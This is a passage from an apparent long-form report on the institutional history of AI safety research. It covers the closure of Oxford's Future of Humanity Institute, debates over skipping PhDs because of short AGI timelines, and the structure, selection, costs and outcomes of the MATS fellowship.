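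FHI also lost some projects because of the faculty's rules. During the first wave of COVID-19, Jan Kulveit led a forecasting project and wanted to extend it worldwide. A donor offered the money, but accepting it would have been too difficult for the university, partly because Kulveit wanted to pay outside software engineers. He told Ough that he began to worry about how a university would cope with the other emergencies FHI studied.

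Attempts to improve FHI's relations with the university failed or backfired. FHI asked Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor for more autonomy, and staff say this was badly received. In August 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had created FHI's programme for young researchers, resigned. In his letter he praised Bostrom's ideas but criticised his management, saying Bostrom had put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Somebody passed the letter to the faculty, and Bostrom thought it set FHI back by about a year.

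Senior staff at FHI considered handing its management to a chief executive, joining an Oxford college, moving to the Faculty of Physics or leaving the university. They were reluctant to give up the connection with Oxford. Bostrom later said he wished he had closed FHI himself in 2019 or 2020.

In January 2023 Bostrom published an email he had sent to a mailing list in 1996, when he was 23, because he had learned a critic was about to release it. In it he had written that black people were less intelligent than white people and had quoted a racial slur. He apologised and called the email disgusting, though some FHI staff thought the apology insensitive. The university suspended him while it investigated. In August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere.

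Late in 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts. FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

### Competing explanations

In its public statement, Oxford explained very little about why it closed FHI. It said the decision followed a regular review of "the best structures for conducting our academic research", and it acknowledged FHI's contribution to the field. Bostrom told Ough that the university privately cited a lack of "operational bandwidth" and, when he asked, said the email had played no part. Oxford has not disputed his account.

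The freeze began about two years before Bostrom published the email, so the email cannot have caused it. But the email may have influenced the decision on contracts, since it damaged FHI's reputation when the institute needed allies. The collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency business in late 2022 also damaged FHI's reputation, because he had been a prominent donor in effective altruism.

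The complaint about bandwidth is plausible. Sandberg also says the faculty had too little administrative capacity, and an office set up to employ philosophers would struggle with the grants, visitors and short contracts of an institute as large as FHI. But this doesn't explain why the two sides could not use some of the unspent money to hire more administrators. The faculty also didn't apply the same limits to everyone. The Global Priorities Institute, which was in the same faculty, advertised for a *Senior Research Fellow in Philosophy* (2021), apparently during FHI's freeze.

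Simple dislike of the subject is a poor explanation for FHI's closure. *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (Ough, 2025) reports that within four months of the closure, Oxford announced a new Human-Centered AI Lab in the Faculty of Philosophy. The lab promised "big-picture thinking" about AI, with entirely new staff and more attention to classical philosophy. The faculty may have disliked FHI's approach to such questions, and an academic from another department told Ough that the philosophers "didn't have much regard for it".

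FHI's own conduct made things worse. "We did not invest enough in university politics and sociality", Sandberg writes. He admits that FHI several times misjudged how other parts of the university would receive its messages, and kept an informal structure too long as it grew. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former senior member, wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Many of the offences were small. Staff travelled without risk assessments and used Gmail instead of the university's system, and the faculty once had to pay the monthly charges on a guest's SIM card that nobody had cancelled.

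In 2019, FHI's staff listed threats to the institute's survival in a shared document, and several of them already suggested administrative trouble, including a hiring freeze.

Almost all the detailed evidence comes from people who worked at FHI. Several of them said relations with the faculty deteriorated after Chris Timpson became its chair in 2018. Timpson declined to comment. Without the faculty's account, outsiders cannot tell how much the freeze was due to workload, FHI's behaviour, a low opinion of its research or personal hostility. Toby Ord, a philosopher who worked at FHI for most of its history, said at a farewell gathering that its closure was "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than one sufficient cause. He may well be right. Whatever its reasons, the faculty could stop a well-funded institute from hiring for more than three years, which it could not easily have done to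 another department.

### The group that left

FHI's largest team, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), avoided the closure by leaving in 2021. Allan Dafoe, an associate professor at Oxford, had founded it within FHI in 2018 to study how governments and companies should manage AI. It grew out of a programme he had started at FHI in 2017 and a research group at Yale.

The immediate cause of the move was DeepMind's offer of a senior position to Dafoe, according to GovAI's *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*. Oxford would not let him hold posts at both, and GovAI's status as an Oxford centre depended on his university post, so it had to change its leader, its status or both. Its members had already considered becoming a nonprofit because overhead would be much lower and they could take on new activities. Most of them worked at other universities, companies and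 think tanks anyway.

Sandberg says the GovAI team left "to escape bureaucratic restrictions" imposed by the faculty. The two accounts are compatible, because people leaving on good terms have a reason not to criticise their old employer, and FHI could not freely hire when GovAI was leaving. When GovAI relaunched, it advertised for a chief of staff and research fellows. It attributed its plans for more fellowships, prizes and conferences to the flexibility of being a nonprofit. It stayed in the same Oxford building as FHI.

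After leaving the university, GovAI operated temporarily under another charity, Effective Ventures, while it registered as a charity itself. Effective Ventures' trustees had final authority over GovAI but, unlike a faculty, did not need it to fit an academic discipline.

The move also created a conflict-of-interest problem that Oxford's refusal had avoided. A commenter under the GovAI announcement asked how a group co-led by a DeepMind employee could study the regulation of AI companies impartially. GovAI replied that people with a clear conflict of interest would withdraw from the relevant decision, and that no single sector would have a majority on its board. By the relaunch, Dafoe was president in an advisory role, and Ben Garfinkel was running GovAI as acting director.

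### Institutes that stayed

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) seemed to have solved FHI's problem. It opened in the Faculty of Philosophy in January 2018 to study how to do the most good, with £2 million from Open Philanthropy and another £2 million promised by two private donors, according to the EA Forum's *Global Priorities Institute*. AI safety was only part of its work, which included papers on how to design an AI system that does not resist being switched off. Its first director, Hilary Greaves, was an Oxford philosopher, and its staff published widely in ordinary philosophy and economics journals. Open Philanthropy later gave it £2,395,000 more for running costs.

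Ough noted in both his accounts that the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) had survived in the faculty that closed FHI, and described it as easier for academics to understand. But GPI closed at the end of July 2025, after seven years, and its farewell page gives no reason. A conventional publishing record and money from the same large donor were evidently not enough to make it permanent. It had also come to depend on a visiting director, Greaves's successor Eva Vivalt, who was on leave from the University of Toronto and still going back there to teach, as Vivalt explained in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*.

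The centre for practical ethics that shared FHI's offices for many years is a better example of survival. It opened in 2003, two years before FHI, and is now the Uehiro Oxford Institute. Its subject is a recognised branch of philosophy, and at least two of its recent directors have been Oxford professors of philosophy, so it has had people in permanent posts to take over (the Oxford Humanities Division's *New Interim Director for Uehiro Oxford Institute* describes one such change). It also offers a master's degree, which its *UOI Annual Report 2026* (2026) calls one of the university's most successful programmes. Students on a degree course bring in fees and need teachers, which gives a university a reason to keep the staff. The report also thanks the foundation that still supports the institute.

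Berkeley's CHAI had most of the same advantages. Stuart Russell was already a senior professor in a department that taught AI, and his students could earn ordinary doctorates in computer science. The department could judge job candidates in machine learning without outside help. CHAI was still active in 2025, but other universities had no obvious equivalent of Russell.

Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk is closer to FHI in subject. Ó hÉigeartaigh, then FHI's administrator, helped to set it up in 2012 and became its first executive director, travelling between Oxford and Cambridge. Sandberg calls the centre and FHI "sibling institutes" that took different approaches to similar questions. In 2025, McAleese's list of governance organisations still included two Cambridge centres, so an institute with a broad subject can survive at some universities.

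These cases are few, and the Oxford ones shared a university and sometimes a donor. They suggest that a permanent professor and a matching department help most, since both make the host willing to hire the institute's people. A degree programme may help too, though CHAI managed without one of its own. Oxford has continued to train people in the field. In November 2025, AIGI, an AI governance group at the university, welcomed new doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers (AIGI, 2025).

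Several people from the closed institutes, however, have moved to nonprofits. By 2025 Ord and Fin Moorhouse, both formerly of FHI, were working with GPI's William MacAskill at Forethought, which studies the transition to AI more capable than people. Forethought is in Oxford but isn't affiliated with the university. Donors had been willing to pay for this kind of work at the university, and many of the researchers had wanted to stay. The lack of a suitable department, which had kept the first organisations outside universities, later helped push researchers out of Oxford University.

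## From 2021: short timelines as a reason to skip the academic route

In 2012 MIRI's forecast for AGI still left plenty of time for a doctorate. By March 2023 the median forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was July 2027, as the careers adviser Lawsen (2023) noted in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines*. A student who began a doctorate in autumn 2023 would finish about a year after the forecast date.

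People in the field call such forecasts timelines, and short timelines became an argument against graduate school. A doctorate takes about five years and a professorship much longer. If AI powerful enough to determine humanity's future arrives first, the training will come too late to be useful, while research done now might still help. By this reasoning, someone who expects such AI soon should start work at once in a company or nonprofit, or on a personal grant.

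### People who skipped or left university

*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* is an essay by someone who quit a doctorate in Germany after becoming unhappy and unproductive and losing faith that the work would have an impact. It warns that a doctorate can take three to seven years, which is a long time if timelines might be short. Its five other objections include students' poor access to large models and the small number of academic papers that ever influence a company.

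In the forum post *How should my timelines influence my career choice*, a master's student in Amsterdam asked whether to become an engineer instead of spending four or five years on a doctorate. The student enjoyed research more, but recent progress had raised their estimate of the chance of human-level AI within 15 years to about 50%. *AI safety researcher career review* describes a man called Daniel who was hired after preparing for a job interview for six weeks, whereas a doctorate might have taken him six years.

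Alice Blair enrolled at MIT as an undergraduate in 2023 and later left. She explained why to Forbes, in an interview relayed by Futurism: "I was concerned I might not be alive to graduate because of AGI".

These accounts don't show how many people stayed out of universities because of short timelines, and several of the people had other reasons. An independent researcher who replied to Lawsen said that the difference in pay had been a big reason for avoiding a doctorate. Some people drew the opposite conclusion from short timelines. A commenter on *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines* had often heard newcomers say that they could achieve nothing if AI came soon, so they might as well do a doctorate and prepare for the case where it came later.

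### What a doctorate delays

Lawsen thought a doctorate was usually closer to a junior research job than to the pure preparation assumed in the argument for skipping it, although American students often spend much of their first year or two in classes. He pointed out that Collin Burns had written a notable recent paper in the second year of his doctorate. A student working on safety loses much less time than one who studies something unrelated to gain skills.

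The argument also assumes that a beginner can do useful work straight away. *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines* questions this, because many newcomers who rush into urgent projects lack the experience to make much difference. A commenter replied that a few people had made useful contributions within a year, though they generally already had a background in AI or machine learning.

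Whether short timelines are a good reason to skip a doctorate probably depends on the job. *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* (Gleave, Ortega and McGowan, 2024) distinguishes engineers, who carry out experiments, from research leads, who devise new lines of research and supervise others. The essay mainly gives the views of Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's founder. He advised would-be engineers to join a good team immediately, since they would learn faster there. Becoming a research lead typically takes about five years, and he thought a doctorate was usually the best route. Gleave accepted that this was unattractive to anyone who expected transformative AI within five years. But if learning to lead research takes about that long by any route, skipping the doctorate doesn't save five years, and mostly helps people who are content to work on someone else's ideas, at least at first.

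Students can also leave early. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, written in late 2024, recommends that even people who are unsure apply, because they can turn down an offer or quit if something better appears. An application takes a few days to a few weeks, but someone who doesn't apply one winter has to wait another year to start. Quitting may upset the student's adviser and make professors warier of the next applicant interested in safety. Still, as Lawsen noted, dropping out of a doctorate is easier than getting into one at short notice.

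### A model of the choice

Lawsen worked through an example using the Metaculus forecast, which gave a 9% chance that AGI had already arrived and a 41% chance that it would arrive after January 2029, about six years away. Someone who did nothing useful for those six years would therefore keep 41 ÷ 91, or 45%, of their career's expected value. The delay would be worthwhile if it made their later work at least 2.2 times as valuable.

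A slightly fuller model can include research done during the doctorate. Suppose a person who starts work now produces 1 unit of useful research a year. Someone who takes a five-year doctorate produces s units a year as a student and q units a year afterwards. Both stop after 40 years, or when decisive AI arrives if that is sooner. If AI has the same chance of arriving every year and the median wait is m years, the expected number of working years between year a and year b is

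(m ÷ ln 2) × (2^(−a/m) − 2^(−b/m)).

The table assumes that a doctorate raises later output by half, so q = 1.5. In the third column, student research counts for nothing (s = 0), and in the fourth it counts half as much as the other person's work (s = 0.5).

| Median arrival of decisive AI | Start work now | Doctorate, s = 0 | Doctorate, s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 5.8 | 3.6 | 5.3 |
| 10 years | 13.5 | 13.9 | 16.1 |
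| 25 years | 24.2 | 29.3 | 31.6 |

Starting work now is better if the median timeline is 4 years, and taking the doctorate is better if it is 25. The doctorate becomes the better choice at about 9 years if student research counts for nothing, and at about 5 years if it counts half.

The size of the benefit from training matters as much as the date. If a doctorate raises later output by only a quarter, the two flipping points move to about 23 and 9 years. If it doubles output, they fall to about 5 and 3. This supports Lawsen's main claim, that a person's fit with a particular doctorate should usually count for more than the forecast. Few applicants can know their own value of q, but they can learn a lot about a supervisor.

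If the yearly chance of AI arriving is constant, uncertainty about the date favours a doctorate, because AI may take much longer than the median. With a median of ten years, there is a 25% chance that it takes more than twenty. A doctorate with s = 0 becomes worthwhile at a median of 9 years, whereas if everyone knew the exact date, AI would have to be 15 years away. Gleave had written that a ten-year timeframe would still leave about five years for research after training. A reader objected that AI expected within ten years might arrive in one, so people should start research as soon as possible. That advice suits someone who is 90% sure that AI will arrive within ten years, because at a constant yearly chance this implies a median of only three.

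In the model, a year of research is equally valuable whenever it happens. In a reply to Lawsen, Benjamin Todd argued that earlier work is worth more. He thought the AI safety community was growing by at least 40% a year, so each person's contribution would matter less later. He estimated that moving a year of community-building work one year earlier made it 10 to 20% more valuable. Some research also has to happen in sequence, so 100 people working for one year can't achieve nearly as much as 10 people working for ten.

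This objection is strong because if research lost value at 15% a year, a median of 25 years would have the same effect in the model as a median of about 4, and the doctorate would lose in both columns. But Lawsen answered that Todd's growth estimate might not apply to research leads, who could become more useful as more junior people needed direction. Researchers would also understand the problem better when advanced AI was close. He added that a doctorate removes a person's most junior years of work, which are probably their least valuable. Neither Lawsen nor Todd could measure these effects, so the model can't show whether a doctorate is the better choice for any individual.

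### How far to trust the forecasts

The forecasts people used for this decision varied widely. *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines* asks readers to plan separately for AGI in 2027, 2032 and 2042, estimate how much good each plan would do, and weight the results by how likely they think each date is. One commenter, who thought AGI would probably arrive within five years, objected that these dates were too late. Another had a median estimate of about 15 years. In the model above, with q = 1.5 and s = 0, these two people would make opposite choices.

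Lawsen didn't think anyone could forecast AGI reliably. He advised people to spread their probability over a wider range of dates than Metaculus did, and not to treat the median as the date AGI would arrive.

In early 2023, Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI before August 2024, and that date passed without it. The other 75% was on later dates. Removing the dates that had passed, and ignoring everything else learned in the meantime, would have raised the chance of arrival after January 2029 from 41% to 41 ÷ 75, or 55%. But forecasters did learn other things, including how fast the models were improving. In late 2026, someone who began a six-year doctorate in January 2023 would still have more than two years to go, so it is too early to say whether that student chose badly.

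A five-year doctorate begun in 2021 would have ended in 2026, before even the July 2027 median. Short timelines would therefore have been a poor reason to skip it, unless the student could have done especially valuable work in those five years instead.

A few of the people who left or skipped university have described how it turned out. The German student called quitting a great decision in *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*. Blair became a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety and had no plans to return to MIT. The independent researcher who had avoided a doctorate over pay was less sure. He valued choosing which skills to learn, but found it hard to learn academic rigour alone and worried that his lack of prestige would hinder his plans. People who found no work in the field have less reason to write about it, so these cases can't show how well the choice usually works out.

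Nate Soares, MIRI's president, acted on his expectations even earlier, although his decision was about savings. He has paid nothing into his American retirement account for about ten years, according to International Business Times UK's *Former Google Engineer Believes AI Could Wipe Out Humanity Within 10 Years*. He now puts the chance of AI causing human extinction in less than a decade at above 50%. Someone who skipped a doctorate for the same reason when Soares stopped saving would have had time to finish one and work for another five years, though he may still be right about the coming decade.

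### Three months for a conference

Short timelines also discouraged people from publishing through academic channels. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, and compared three months at the frontier to three years elsewhere. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that someone who expects AGI to take off within two years might feel that "we can't be standing around writing."

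Hobbhahn's complaint is a better argument for preprints than for avoiding conferences, since a researcher can post a paper immediately and still submit it. Hilton's point is harder to answer, because preprints also take time to write. If a researcher has two years left and each write-up takes two months, each one uses a twelfth of that time.

But timelines were probably not the main reason safety researchers stayed away from conferences. According to Transformer, David Krueger listed in 2023 the three reasons that those outside academia usually gave him. Two had little to do with time: the researchers already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, and they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers. The third was that they were too busy with other things and nobody wanted to do it.

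### If many people are wrong together

One person who skips a doctorate and is wrong about timelines may lose little, but if many people do the same, the field could run short of senior people. Gleave already considered research leads one of the main shortages in AI safety. He also warned that safety nonprofits often employ fairly junior researchers, who may not be able to mentor others well. If it became clear in 2033 that the field needed more professors, people who started doctorates that year would finish in about 2038, and their own first doctoral students no earlier than about 2043.

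Todd's advice shows how a reasonable bet on short timelines could still leave few people preparing for longer ones. He imagined someone who thought AI was equally likely to arrive within ten years, in the medium term, or later. Because the community might have more influence if AI came soon, he suggested that it could put about 70% of its people on the first case and 15% on each of the others. Only 30% would then be preparing for the two later cases, which together had a two-thirds chance of happening.

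Tristan Cook, another commenter, wanted the community to estimate how many of its members should do doctorates, and thought shorter timelines had probably lowered that number. Lawsen doubted that such central planning was a sensible way to allocate people. It would also be a mistake for every newcomer to take a doctorate, because the field would produce less research in the meantime, as a commenter on *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines* pointed out.

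Researchers can become senior without a doctorate. According to *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, the leaders of the interpretability teams at Google and Anthropic have no graduate degrees, although Gleave observed that most research leads at the big companies seem to have doctorates. Professors can also move into safety from other subjects. In *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety*, a doctoral student at the University of Amsterdam reported that one faculty member wanted to design a course on how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and that four others were at least starting to read about the risks. If enough professors move into safety, they could replace the supervisors lost when people skip doctorates.

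## From 2021: training researchers outside doctoral programmes

A student who chose a doctorate still needed a professor to supervise it. Probably only a handful of professors were suitable in 2018, though there is no good count. In 2016, Open Philanthropy knew of no other academic as senior as Stuart Russell who was as focused on the risks of AI.

80,000 Hours' *Potential PhD Supervisors, AI Alignment / Safety* names 58 people. The list is undated and at least partly out of date, since it places David Krueger at Cambridge, and he has since moved to Montreal. Only 11 of the 58 lead groups that McAleese counted in 2025. Most of the others are better known for other work, such as language processing or statistics, though a student interested in safety could plausibly work with them. The list also places Daniel Murfet at Melbourne, but by January 2026 a colleague in the field described him as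 a researcher at Timaeus, a safety nonprofit.

By 2026 some universities had their own lists of possible supervisors, but they defined the field very broadly. The University of Edinburgh's *Trustworthiness, ethics, safety, security and privacy* includes professors of cryptography and quantum programming. New doctoral places were also opening. That October an AI security company agreed to fund a doctoral student in a University of Virginia laboratory, according to the UVA School of Data Science's *As AI Agents Advance, New Fellowship Backs UVA Safety Research* (2026). The number of possible supervisors had probably grown from a handful to several dozen, but far fewer worked mainly on safety.

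Students whose advisers didn't know AI safety looked for help elsewhere. AISIG's *Research Hub*, run by a student group, matches them with experienced outside researchers and pays for some computing. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Community* lists academics whom applicants for its doctoral fellowships can approach as mentors. Some students took time away from their doctorates to join a mentored fellowship. One of them told MATS, the largest fellowship programme, that leaving to work on something unrelated to their thesis had slightly hurt their relationship with their supervisor.

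Student demand also changed what some professors worked on. According to Transformer, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote in 2024 that academics in natural language processing were taking up mechanistic interpretability partly because "students need advisors".

### How MATS works

MATS began in the winter of 2021–22 as a project of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. Victor Warlop and Oliver Zhang ran a pilot for about five people, chosen by nomination from an introductory course on AI safety. One participant, Ryan Kidd, joined the staff straight afterwards and now co-directs the programme. A couple of years after the pilot, MATS outgrew the charity that handled its money and became a separate nonprofit. Kidd described the programme's history in a January 2026 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*.

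In the winter of 2023–24 the MATS programme had 63 scholars and 20 mentors. MATS's *Summer 2026* gives figures of 120 fellows and 100 mentors for the largest cohort so far. From 2026 the programme runs three cohorts a year instead of two.

A committee of 20 to 40 senior researchers and heads of organisations rates mentor applicants. Most mentors work at AI companies, safety nonprofits or government bodies, and each takes a few fellows. Filan's *MATS Mentor Selection* describes an earlier cohort in which the typical scholar shared a mentor with only one other person.

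The main programme lasts 10 to 12 weeks, mostly in Berkeley or London. A fellow agrees a project with the mentor, writes a research plan and presents a poster at a closing symposium. A research manager on the MATS staff checks on progress and helps when a project stalls. Fellows can then apply to continue for another 6 to 12 months, and about 75% continue. The decision depends on the mentor's endorsement and on reviewers who assess the plan and poster without knowing whose they are, according to MATS (2026).

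MATS (2026) announced a stipend of $5,000 a month, a computing budget of $8,000 a month, and free housing and meals for fellows in autumn 2026. Pay does not seem to be the main attraction. In a survey of early alumni, 30% said they would have come without a stipend, and MATS cut the rate from $40 to $30 an hour in 2023 after hearing from alumni.

### How many people apply

Transformer reported in late 2025 that applications to MATS had risen roughly twentyfold in three years. MATS's own figures, in *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, show much slower growth.

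| Cohort | Completed applications |
|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 1,184 |
| Winter 2024–25 | 878 |
| Summer 2025 | 1,454 |
| Winter 2025–26 | 1,296 |
| Summer 2026 | 2,210 |

MATS received 381 answers to a question on its interest form for summer 2023. Growth from 381 to 2,210 is about sixfold in three years, but the true rise may be larger because an interest form takes less effort to complete than an application. Kidd's estimate of 1.4 to 1.7 times a year implies a 2.7-fold to 4.9-fold rise over three years. Transformer may have started from one of the tiny 2022 rounds or counted unfinished forms.

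### How MATS chooses fellows

In summer 2026 a language model first removed applicants who clearly fell short. Language models then graded the rest against written criteria. For experimental research, the largest track, the total was

score = 0.50R + 0.35T + 0.15S,

where R stands for research skills, S for soft skills such as communication, and T for technical skills. T was itself made up of machine learning (50%), software engineering (30%) and mathematics (20%). MATS multiplied R by 0.85 if the applicant's experience was in an adjacent area and by 0.60 if it was in a distant one. Someone with full marks but a distant background would therefore score 80 out of 100. MATS advertises for people whom traditional routes overlook, but like a doctoral admissions committee it puts people who change fields at a disadvantage.

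About 600 applicants advanced to the mentors, who ranked them, and MATS made about 120 offers, or one for every 18 people who had applied. The selection is only a rough guide to who will do well. MATS (2026) found that application data explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings in three successive cohorts. Scores on a commercial coding test strongly predicted who got in but were almost unrelated to the ratings. The test may still have been useful, because MATS had already turned away most people with low scores and could not see how they would have performed.

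### Other programmes

ARENA is a short full-time course in the machine-learning engineering that safety experiments require, taught mainly through coding exercises. AI Safety Camp puts part-time volunteers into small teams, each led by the person who proposed its project, so participants learn to do research together. SPAR pairs students with mentors for remote projects they can do part-time alongside a degree. Company fellowships such as Anthropic's teach people to do research the way the company's own teams do, and are even more selective than MATS. Kidd thought Anthropic accepted about 2% of applicants. People often take several of these programmes in turn, and Kidd recommends the smaller ones as preparation for MATS.

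### A fellowship and a doctorate compared

| | MATS fellowship | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 10 to 12 weeks, then 6 to 12 months for most | About five years |
| Breadth | Usually one project, plus seminars | Usually several projects, often with courses |
| Critics | Mentor, other fellows, symposium visitors | Supervisor, thesis examiners, conference reviewers |
| Time to recover from a failed project | Weeks | Months or years |
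| Credential | Mentor's reference and perhaps a paper | Degree |

Fellows get more supervision each week than many doctoral students but much less in total. In 2023, MATS fellows spent one to two hours a week with their mentor, or 12 to 24 hours over 12 weeks. The University of Oxford expects students at one of its doctoral centres for AI to meet their supervisor at least once every two weeks. At an hour per meeting, that is at least 130 hours over five years. Mentors usually meet fellows less often during the extension.

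In the survey of early alumni, 82% called their peers a major part of what they gained from MATS, and 72% said the same of mentorship. In 2022, few university departments could have offered a shared office full of people working on safety, and a lone student with an uninterested supervisor would have badly missed having such colleagues.

A doctorate is much better for someone whose first idea fails, because a doctoral student can lose a year and still write a good thesis. A fellow who spends eight weeks on a dead end has little to show the reviewers who decide on the extension, so fellows are safer choosing a project that is certain to produce something. But someone who finds that research doesn't suit them loses only a few months in a fellowship.

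The autumn 2026 rates are $5,000 a month for living expenses and $8,000 a month for computing, and this estimate assumes the extension pays the same. When Open Philanthropy assessed FLI's first grants, it expected one graduate student to cost more than $60,000 a year.

| | Months | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-week fellowship | 2.3 | $30,000 |
| With a 6-month extension | 8.3 | $108,000 |
| With a 12-month extension | 14.3 | $186,000 |
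| Five-year doctorate | 60 | More than $300,000 |

If 75% of fellows take a six-month extension and 75% of all fellows end up working in the field, the cost per working researcher is

(30,000 + 0.75 × 78,000) ÷ 0.75 = $118,000.

With 12-month extensions, it would be $196,000. These totals leave out fellows' housing and meals, the MATS staff, and mentors' time, most of which their employers pay for. The doctoral figure is about a decade old, so it is probably too low as well.

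The fellowship looks cheaper largely because universities have already done much of the training. About 15% of fellows have a doctorate, and only about 20% have no degree. A donor usually pays for just the last few months of an education that took many years, so the comparison is little help in estimating what it would cost to train researchers without universities.

### What fellows go on to do

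According to MATS, 75% of those who took part before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. In January 2026, Kidd put the share at 80% of 446 fellows. That figure includes independent researchers living on grants. The difference may come from larger recent cohorts, in which more people are still looking for work, or from a change in how MATS counts.

Both figures are close to the result of a 2024 survey, in which 56 of 72 respondents (78%) said they were working on alignment. But only 46% of alumni replied, which implies a total of about 157. The true share was 36% if none of the non-respondents worked on alignment, and 90% if all of them did. It was probably below 78%, because people who have left a field are less likely to answer a survey about it.

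Fellows have also published a good deal. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports that 203 of the 295 fellows (69%) in the cohorts from winter 2023–24 to summer 2025 had at least one publication. In the July 2026 classification of conference papers, MATS ranked just ahead of Mila, with 48 safety papers to Mila's 46. That count favours fellowships, because it credited a paper to MATS even if the authors mentioned the programme only in their acknowledgements.

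It is much harder to tell how much of this MATS caused. People admitted at a rate of one in 18 are able and already committed, and many would have found another way into the field. In the 2024 survey, 78% of respondents thought their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, but "possibly" can mean even a small chance, and people are poor judges of what they would have done otherwise. A fairer test would be to wait a few years and then compare the last people admitted with the 63 on the summer 2026 waiting list.

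In a 2025 survey, MATS alumni described how the programme had helped them. MATS warns that the 123 people who replied were disproportionately engaged and successful. They most often mentioned better skills (32 mentions), a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). A degree from a respected department also provides the last three, which suggests that MATS works as a credential even though it doesn't award one.

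Averages may also be a poor measure of MATS's impact. In a discussion of the summer 2023 cohort, a member of the MATS team found it plausible that the top one to five scholars accounted for most of it. Around 10% of alumni have helped to found a safety organisation or research team, and one respondent said that Apollo Research would not exist without MATS.

### Too few people to lead

Kidd's team interviewed 31 lab leaders and hiring managers in AI safety about the researchers they needed, and sorted those researchers into three kinds. Connectors turn a theoretical worry into a new line of experiments, iterators carry out and improve the experiments, and amplifiers manage other researchers. Most organisations wanted iterators, but those with 10 to 30 staff wanted amplifiers most. Hardly anyone advertised for connectors, since good connectors usually lead organisations already.

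Hiring managers told Kidd that they had money and vacancies but that applicants were "not at our bar". Teams were growing so fast that new recruits soon had to supervise others. Kidd said some managers at OpenAI had 10 to 20 people reporting to them, and one at Anthropic had 18. A three-month fellowship can do little to prepare someone to supervise, because fellows are learning to run one project under somebody else's direction.

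Meanwhile, the number of people trying to enter the field has grown faster than the field itself. Kidd cited McAleese's data for growth of about 25% a year in the number of people employed in the field, and compared this with growth of about 50% a year in applications to MATS. At those rates, the number of MATS applications per job in the field rises by 20% a year, or 73% in three years.

MATS did not create this shortage. Doctorates were too slow to relieve it, and few supervisors could take more students. The programme has helped some people to lead sooner than a university would have let them. But Kidd said that for the most talented, such as Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn, the programme mainly had to avoid getting in their way, so their success is weak evidence that a fellowship can teach leadership. He also found that people with earlier research experience did much better in MATS, and suggested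 that many readers should stay at university and finish a doctorate.

### Old methods and crowded topics

Researchers in language processing have complained that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability ignore the main academic conferences and "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods, according to Transformer. Nobody seems to have counted how often this happens. A short fellowship could encourage it, because a fellow with 12 weeks has little time to read decade-old work, and no examiner will ask about it.

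Kidd partly accepts the criticism. He said MATS puts little weight on breadth of knowledge when selecting people, mostly because mentors don't ask for it, and that this may be a weakness. The programme tries to compensate with seminars and contact between research groups.

Fellows also concentrated on interpretability, which was the subject of 52% of the final presentations at MATS in the winter of 2023–24. The organisers responded by planning for fewer mentors in mechanistic interpretability and more in governance, according to Longterm Wiki's *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*. By January 2026 interpretability made up about 26% of the programme, slightly less than tests of what models can do. The two figures measure different things, but the fall is large enough to suggest that the change worked. Interpretability also accounts for 657 of the 2,328 safety papers in the July 2026 classification,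 or 28%, so by then its share at MATS was no higher than at the main conferences.

Governance is still only about 10% of the programme. A commenter on the MATS retrospective worried that the programme was adapting too slowly to the growing importance of policy, and that this produced fellows who disproportionately wanted to join large AI companies. Kidd replies that his committee of experts tends to rate governance proposals lower, and that other fellowships already specialise in governance. The committee may be right, but its members mostly come from the organisations that hire fellows, and they are likely to favour the kind of work they already do.

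### Short grants, and the way back to university

MATS scholars in the winter of 2023–24 found funding a bigger obstacle after the programme than before it, and over 60% still thought their publication record was holding them back. To stay for the extension, they generally had to win a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund or Open Philanthropy, and MATS accepted 36 of the 50 who applied. MATS now funds the extension itself, which postpones the funding problem by up to a year.

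In the 2024 survey, 29% of respondents were independent researchers. One called the life "incredibly grueling and lonesome". Another had applied for safety jobs for years and found short grants too stressful to continue with.

Many fellows use both routes. MATS reported that 48% of its winter 2023–24 scholars were studying for a degree. The proportion of applicants at doctoral level rose from 20% for summer 2024 to 28% for winter 2025–26. The reported figure for summer 2026 is only 8%, but the education figures for that round add up to just 75%, so the drop is probably due to missing data.

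The 2024 report doesn't count how many alumni went on to a doctorate, but it says many were pursuing academia. One was in their first year of graduate school at Oxford, continuing research from the fellowship. Another had returned to Imperial College London and was trying to turn an idea from MATS into a thesis project. A third was pausing a doctorate to join Anthropic. A fourth had got more people at their university interested in alignment, and their adviser was going to teach a safety course the following semester.

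## Public science funders before and after 2023

University researchers usually need grants, and in most sciences governments provide much of the money. AI safety relied on private donors for years before any government started a large programme to fund it. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) opened one in February 2023, and Britain opened a larger one in July 2025.

### How a government grant is made

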